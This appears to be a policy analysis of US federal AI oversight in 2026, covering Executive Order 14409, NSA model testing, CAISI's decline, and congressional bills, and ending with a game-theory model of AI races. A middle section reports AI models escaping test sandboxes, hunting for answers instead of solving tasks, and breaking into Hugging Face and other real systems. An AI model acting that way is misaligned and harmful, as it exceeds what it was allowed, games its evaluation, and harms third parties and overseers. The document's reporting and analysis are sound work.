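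White House staff were meanwhile drafting that order, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly did much of the writing. A version from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it more widely. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to it.

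The version Trump signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the new rules had to consult. BGR found no other notable differences. The dispute between Sacks and the order's supporters was therefore mostly about delay, and it left the NSA's role in place. Sacks declared victory, calling the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without postponing releases. A critic of the order, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, thought Sacks had lost to the administration's safety advocates because nearly everything else in the draft had survived.

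### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in several steps and gave officials until 1 August to build it. The agencies first create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides whether a given model passes the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The remaining steps depend on the developer:

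| Step | Who is responsible | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks | No |
| Apply the "covered" label | Director of the NSA | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
| Choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early | Developer and government together | Yes |

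The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, such as operators of power grids or hospitals. The public might have to wait longer, because the partners would want time with the model too, though news reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release.

The order does not allow the NSA to stop a release, and one clause bars using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. But developers have no say over the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA would apply the label using a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also leaves open how the NSA would assess a model whose developer withheld it from the government.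 The NSA could presumably wait for the release and then use the model like any other customer.

The order gave the Commerce Department a very small role. The agencies building the benchmark and the voluntary framework must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The NSA director must consult other officials before labelling a model, but not the Secretary. The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements, so CAISI's staff could keep testing, but there was no guarantee that anyone would use their results.

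The label also covers only one kind of danger. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order even if it could help someone design a biological weapon or was hard to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a continuing move away from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, and towards security against outside threats.

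The order's focus on hacking largely explains why model testing moved towards the NSA. Mythos was a cybersecurity problem, which is the NSA's business, so the result fits Birkland's view of who gains from a shock. Kingdon's stress on ready plans explains less. The NSA had a head start from the tests Biden ordered in 2024, but CAISI was also ready, with staff, methods and signed agreements. CAISI lacked political support, because Trump's officials associated it with Biden and its first choice of director had worked for a company they were fighting.

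### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. It also sets deadlines for a plan for secure computing centres, a test range for military and intelligence AI, and a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

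The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially alter a system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Many saw this as a response to Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

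The memorandum includes some safety requirements. The AI systems that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, meaning that they work as expected, keep working in unusual conditions, pursue the goals people set for them, and can be monitored and corrected. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must propose standard methods for testing this. These rules protect soldiers and analysts from faulty AI, but they don't address the dangers a model poses to people outside the government.

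In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, emphasises that Trump moved the testing of frontier models into the security agencies from the civilian standards body Biden had used. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself. His main doubt is whether this White House will respect its own written limits. The civil-liberties group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

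Mythos can explain only part of the memorandum. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had also called for faster adoption, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. The new memorandum's call for faster adoption is therefore weak evidence that the shock benefited capability agencies. The change for CAISI was clearer. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, which was one of the two sources of CAISI's role as the companies' main contact. The other was a decision by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which he could easily reverse.

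### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its newer model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 itself remained available only to vetted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to a letter from five Democratic senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

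The department had used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply inside the country, because the rules may treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The US government had never applied them directly to an AI model. According to an analysis on the Harvard Law Review's blog, giving someone access to a model may not count as an "export" or a "release" under these rules.

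Officials did not disclose the reason at the time, but later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the tip apparently came from Amazon and that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The new classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks.

It is hard to tell whether the government acted out of caution or hostility to Anthropic. Lawfare reported in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the decision as proof that the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the motive was a campaign against one company or extreme worry about national security. But officials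 soon treated a competitor similarly. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request.

That same day the department let a group of American companies use Mythos 5 again. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* puts their number at about 100. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again on 1 July. Permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 came a week later.

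Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading AI testers, was among the foreign users who lost access to Mythos, so an American security measure interrupted its work. The senators also pointed out that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and argued that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without notice.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

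Many observers concluded that the government now licensed AI models in practice. Timothy B. Lee reached this view within days of the GPT-5.6 decision, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, which models the system covered and who was allowed to read its rules.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could use it early, and when the company could release it publicly. Executive Order 14409 made none of this compulsory, but every developer had just watched the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models. After that, he thinks, a White House request amounted to an order. He also points out that the Biden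 order Trump repealed had demanded much less of the companies.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, although Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The main argument against his view is legal. Just Security explains that the president could not lawfully have imposed a general licence without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked one. A developer with enough money and patience might therefore have refused and won in court, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried. Anthropic complied but said that the security problem did not justify the measure, and OpenAI said that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

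Conner is right about the effect, at least for those few weeks, because two companies in one month could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed. But unlike applicants for Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences, the AI companies had no published rules and no process for challenging decisions. It is also unclear how durable the officials' power was, since it depended on export rules that a court might find did not apply.

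The secrecy continued after the deadline. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, went to court to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The Commerce Department, using its export powers, and the White House imposed the strongest restraint on any model in these months, apparently without a formal test by either CAISI or the NSA. By the measures used for the earlier crises, this was a large gain in practical authority, but no safety institution received it.

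### The NSA or CAISI as tester

The best argument for the NSA is its expertise. A tester needs to know what a skilled hacker could do with a model, and the NSA employs some of the government's most experienced specialists. Its staff can also try a model against classified networks, which a civilian centre could not do without the right clearances. Keeping the threshold secret gives foreign governments less information about which abilities worry American officials, and makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold. The agency also had some experience with evaluations, because its AI Security Center had already been working on them with CAISI.

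But the NSA's expertise is in hacking. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories know more about nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and Horizon says they could plausibly run tests for those dangers if CAISI's role shrinks. The NSA's expertise is therefore a reason to give it part of the testing, but not necessarily to have it lead.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance and so cannot check whether a classified test measures what it should. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, published or classified, should only be a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and checks on later changes to the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the secret framework includes.

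A deeper objection is that the NSA has a use for dangerous models, since a model that finds unknown flaws helps with both its spying and its defensive work. Those two jobs conflict when the model finds a flaw in widely used software, because defenders want the manufacturer to fix it and spies may prefer that it stay unfixed. The June memorandum sharpened the conflict by telling the security agencies to start using the best models without delay, just as the executive order was offering the NSA an early look at them. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model it receives for testing, but it left the details to the framework. No public evidence shows that the NSA has abused this position, but the public would probably not find out if it did.

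Critics also feared the loss of public reports. CAISI had published its work on DeepSeek's models, and people expect a centre in a standards agency to explain its methods. This loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Moving the work to the NSA mostly removed the possibility that testing would become more open.

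OpenAI made the most prominent case for CAISI. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that the centre already had the "sophisticated testing" the job needed and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also worried that the classified benchmark would leave companies unsure how closely the NSA would examine them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen CAISI for that purpose.

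OpenAI had an interest in this outcome. It already knew CAISI's staff, and CAISI could not stop it from doing anything. The federal law that OpenAI proposed in the week of the executive order would not have given an evaluator that power either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the proposal, points out that the proposed evaluator "cannot block deployment". The proposal does warn, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, of early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The executive order does not address this danger. A test of hacking ability would not measure it, and the NSA has no obvious advantage in measuring it.

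### New duties without new money

These directives moved far more authority than money. The order's tasks depended on funds that Congress had already provided, and it told the White House budget office to look through existing grant programmes for spare money that could go to AI tools for finding software flaws. One of its main creations was a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The administration's emergency budget request that June had no dedicated line for AI software either.

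The NSA is large and its budget is secret, so it could probably absorb the cost of testing a few models a year without new funding. Unfunded duties were harder for CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff in the past year and was on its third acting director. It had to issue new security directives and help hospitals, small banks and local utilities obtain better defences.

CAISI had the least spare capacity. On 20 July Fall resigned as head of CAISI after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department would name a successor within weeks. Until then, Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also run CAISI.

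## How Washington responded to AI break-ins, July to December 2026

On 21 July 2026, the day after Chris Fall resigned from CAISI, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's computer systems, although nobody had told them to. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own models.

The models behind the break-ins came from American companies, which admitted what had happened. No foreign enemy was involved, and the known damage was small. In these ways the break-ins resemble Three Mile Island, an accident that brought the nuclear regulator more money, staff and legal power. The break-ins are the best evidence so far on whether an AI accident would do the same for a safety institution, and after more than four months they had not had that effect. CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year, the Director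 of National Intelligence was leading the government's response, and six companies had promised to hire their own auditors.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI had been measuring how well the two models could hack. It gave them a security problem in an isolated environment, but instead of solving it, they searched for the answers and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. The models reached some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials, fixed the weaknesses and told law enforcement.

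OpenAI's delay in noticing the attack was more worrying than the damage. The company apparently learned what its models had done about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. One of the models was also unreleased and more capable than any that OpenAI offered to the public. The June executive order lets the government see models that developers are about to release, so it does not cover a model that a company keeps internal.

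Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* says that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported others at Google in September. In October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

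There were probably more incidents than these. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who notes that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. OpenAI's announcement also gave other companies a reason to search their own records, so the cluster of disclosures does not prove that models suddenly became more dangerous in July.

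Nobody acted on a similar incident in Ohio before the Three Mile Island accident, and OpenAI may also have had a warning. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-in.

### Three bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the break-ins. It would require developers to disclose significant risks and incidents. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

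The second bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

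The bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if a company ignored an emergency order.

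The larger fine would deter companies with higher revenue less. The smallest system covered would earn $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a system that earned $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and a company in a close race might decide to pay it.

Even so, no American agency has such a power now. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models in June, it had to use export controls. Homeland Security is a security department, but it has less reason than the NSA to want a dangerous model kept in service, because its cyber agency, CISA, does not spy on foreign networks. Though already short of staff, the department would be a safety institution in this role.

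The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and it applies to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's models were being tested, and one of them was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but Congress could settle the point by changing a few words.

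The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Based on a draft they published in June, it would set up federal oversight of the most advanced AI. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave developers under less restraint than no federal law.

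Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks later, Johnson appeared at the White House with Trump and the companies' chief executives, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation. He said that rapid progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". Obernolte and Lieu, two of the people now writing bills, had chaired and co-chaired that task force and had already spent one Congress seeking consensus.

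In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and the proposals were ready, but the politics were unfavorable. Two of the proposals had existed in some form before the first disclosure, but the president opposed federal legislation and the House leadership would not bring any forward. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory in which the side with a finished plan wins.

Congress may still act. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, but that speed was exceptional. Congress did not raise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maximum fines until the year after the Three Mile Island accident. At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. If it does not pass by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

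### Agreements that the public could not read

In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. They wanted governments to be able to slow this development later, but did not ask for an immediate halt.

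The administration preferred to deal with the companies privately. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that by 5 August it was working with them on secret safety measures and lawmakers were attacking its "ad-hoc" strategy. The companies also offered ideas, partly to keep their federal contracts. Those contracts give the government some power over developers without any new law, but the government is a poor enforcer when it badly wants the product, and the June memorandum had told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models without delay.

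In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but he did not say which companies were taking part.

That wish has two plausible explanations. One is that a tester who sees only the models companies choose to submit will miss the dangerous ones, and the July break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released. The other is that access to everything would help the NSA spy.

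In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), circulated by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress needs to see the existing rules while it writes guardrails into law, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the text in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

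Secrecy is easier to defend for the test questions and the threshold than for the rules on who sees a model, how long they may keep it and what they may do with it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies and announced a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign it. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered the federal government to use it the same day.

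The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking. They also accepted outside evaluation and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

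Trump thought outside inspection would be difficult because the models are complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used them for harm. That may work against criminals, but no criminal used the models in the July break-in. Vice President JD Vance also said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

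The signatories disagreed with the White House about what they had signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's, called it a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", which is compatible with both views.

The promises had no dates until December. After a meeting with the administration, the companies accepted these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

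| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal group to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check its compliance |

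These are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet looked at a model.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the inspection body that electric utilities set up after Three Mile Island, but the Accord has no such backing. Its design is closer to the checks on company accounts, which also rely on internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress strengthened those checks in 2002 and created a public board to inspect the auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may not get a strict one.

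The courts could supply some of the missing pressure on AI developers. In a California class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share sale. A large damages award would worry other developers, but it could take years, and courts can act only after someone has been harmed.

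### The intelligence director takes the lead

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

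The members include Clayton's three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Associated Press' list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

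By the measures used for the earlier crises, this gave the lead role to the head of the intelligence agencies. But that office has been weak since Congress created it, and Trump may have chosen Clayton more for himself than for the office he holds. Clayton regulated large companies as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, and the task force's first visible achievement was a set of deadlines for safety checks. However, the task force has no statute to preserve it, so it could disappear when Clayton leaves if it depends on his standing with the president.

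The Force's two aims, protecting the public and keeping the United States ahead of China, can also conflict. If an auditor found a serious fault in a model that gave the United States its lead, the Force would have to weigh one aim against the other. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice in 1949, and Truman decided it by asking what the Soviet Union would do.

### CAISSI in the autumn

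In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. In the autumn CAISI, which still had no permanent head, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in under three years.

Two former officials told the Associated Press for a November story that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that officials would alter or bury unwelcome findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work.

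Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. CAISI's main weakness in the spring was a lack of political support, and after Sputnik the president's scientific advisers gained influence because they could see Eisenhower regularly. But Killian's job was to give private advice, while a testing centre needs to be able to publish a bad result. The closer parallel is the privacy board created after September 11, which was supposed to criticise the government in public. When it sat inside the president's office, the White House rewrote its first annual report.

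The centre had received no extra money by November. Three think tanks, CNAS, the Institute for Progress and the America First Policy Institute, had recommended giving it $59 million to $100 million a year, and its budget was about an eighth of the midpoint of that range. Former Trump officials founded the America First Policy Institute, so the increase is not simply a Democratic cause, and the sum is tiny for the White House. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in late October, called for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately.

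### Who had gained by December

Much of what the security agencies held in December they had already held in early July. The table separates the two dates:

| | Early July 2026 | Early December 2026 | Did the break-ins cause a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI | $10m a year; voluntary testing agreements; a director | $10m a year; no permanent head; no published research | Probably not; the director resigned the day before the first disclosure |
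| NSA | Authority to label covered frontier models | The same authority; a key role in voluntary testing | Little, since its role dates from June |
| Director of National Intelligence | A part in writing test methods for security agencies | Leads the Super Intelligence Force | Probably |
| Homeland Security | No power to shut down a model | The same; a bill in committee | Not yet |
| Pentagon | Orders to adopt the best models quickly | The same; a vice chair on the Force | Only the seat on the Force |
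| AI companies | Few binding federal duties | New promises, with control over how to keep them | Yes |

The NSA's spending on testing is not public, so it cannot be compared with CAISSI's $10 million, and the Pentagon's budgets offer little evidence of the break-ins' effect. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, and the administration had drawn up its fiscal 2027 request before OpenAI's disclosure, so any growth in military AI spending in those two requests was planned before the disclosure. The fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will be the first that officials could have written with the break-ins in mind, for both CAISSI and the Pentagon.

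Plans for military AI did not slow down either. The day after the companies signed the Accord, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke to troops at the Marine base at Quantico, and Defense One reported that he planned an "Autonomous Warfare Command". Nothing suggests that the break-ins prompted this plan, but they did not make the Pentagon visibly more cautious about giving AI a larger role in war.

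The companies therefore gained the most in the second half of 2026. They accepted more scrutiny, but they will choose the auditors, write the internal standards and face no stated penalty for failure. Within government, an intelligence official got the lead role, and no safety institution made measurable gains.

The AI break-ins were a milder shock than Three Mile Island, which is one reason to be careful with the comparison. About 140,000 people in Pennsylvania left their homes after the nuclear accident, while most Americans knew of the break-ins only from the news. CAISI also lacked the large staff and licensing powers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had before the accident. The break-ins were hacking incidents, so they were easy to treat as a matter for the security agencies, even though no enemy was involved. An AI accident in a hospital or on a railway might have given a civilian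 regulator a better claim to respond.

### Whether the security agencies are now doing safety work

A supporter of the administration could argue that safety work has moved to agencies with more influence rather than lost ground. The NSA is well placed to judge whether a model could break into a network. The Force has obtained promises, with dates attached, about monitoring whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended (its alignment), which the June order did not address. Even CNAS, which wants far more work on alignment, would build on the new arrangement by extending the June order's testing framework to models that companies use internally, alongside a much better funded CAISI.

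Even critics who accept all of this can object that nobody outside the government can check it. The framework is unpublished, the NSA has not named the participating companies, CAISSI no longer publishes its research, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the Accord. No independent body reviews AI testing as the privacy board reviewed the telephone records programme in 2014.

The agencies may be testing carefully even as public oversight shrinks, and secrecy makes it hard to know how carefully. The most informative evidence would be a case in which a security agency delayed a model it wanted for itself after finding a danger in it, but no such case has become public.

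It is easier to show a loss of public oversight than a gain in safety. CAISI stopped publishing research, which left the public with less information, but it was never a working regulator because it had no power to block a model.

### Amodei's proposal and the next Congress

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what a law should contain. Companies developing the most advanced AI would have to assess the risks and submit to outside tests, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

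The plan would fill the gap that the July break-in exposed by letting evaluators inside a laboratory examine a model long before its release. The June order and the Kill Switch Act both focus on models that a company offers to others. The plan would also give the government legal power over training, which no American agency has.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would suit it. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand delays that might put a smaller rival out of business, and it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. This financial interest is a good reason to examine the plan's details, especially the definition of which companies are covered. But it is a poor argument for the Accord, under which the companies write their own standards and hire their own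 auditors. A public body with legal powers and published rules is a better safeguard against industry control than a private promise.

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are more likely to support such a law. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House, and he is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But committees can hold hearings without his signature, and their new chairs can subpoena the testing framework that the White House has refused to publish.

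## What formal models, crisis exercises and analysts predict

The AI break-ins of 2026 did little damage, so they are a limited guide to how governments would respond to a serious disaster. Researchers have tried to predict that response with mathematical models of an AI race and with exercises in which officials act out an emergency.

### Why a frightening disaster might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, concludes that a warning shot alone would probably not slow the two countries down.

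The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. What each can expect depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of a safe AGI
- π, the probability that the AGI is safe
- I, the leader's cost of deploying it
- S, the share of the value that goes to the follower
- D, the damage that a disaster would do to each country

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

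Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

If the AGI is unsafe, the disaster is global and harms the follower as much as the leader, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I, which does not contain D. A country that expects its rival to deploy will face the danger whether or not it deploys first, so the danger gives it no reason to wait.

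Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is close to zero. Suppose that V is 100, I is 10 and π is 0.8, in arbitrary units, and that a warning shot doubles both countries' estimate of D from 500 to 1,000:

| | Before the warning shot | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 70 | 70 |
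| Neither country deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deploying first is an expected loss but beats following by 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which a country would deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5 before the warning shot and from 12.5 to 262.5 after it. Greater fear widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk but not the prize needed to start the race.

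A warning shot speeds up the race if each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With S at zero, the advantage of leading is then π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)), which grows with D, so the country most afraid of a disaster has the most reason to hurry. If a country puts the probability of safety at 0.8 for its own AGI and 0.7 for its rival's, the warning shot in the example raises the advantage from 120 to 170. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies already reason this way when they justify competing with developers they consider less careful.

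Under the same formula, if the country trusted its rival's AGI at 0.8 and its own at only 0.7, the advantage of leading would fall from 10 to −40. An accident that discredited a country's own AI could therefore slow that country down, but only if its officials accepted that the rival's AI was safer, which few governments would. If the accident instead made both countries' AI look less safe, the advantage would shrink but not disappear. In the example, a country would become indifferent between leading and following only if π fell to 0.1.

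### Which assumptions the result depends on

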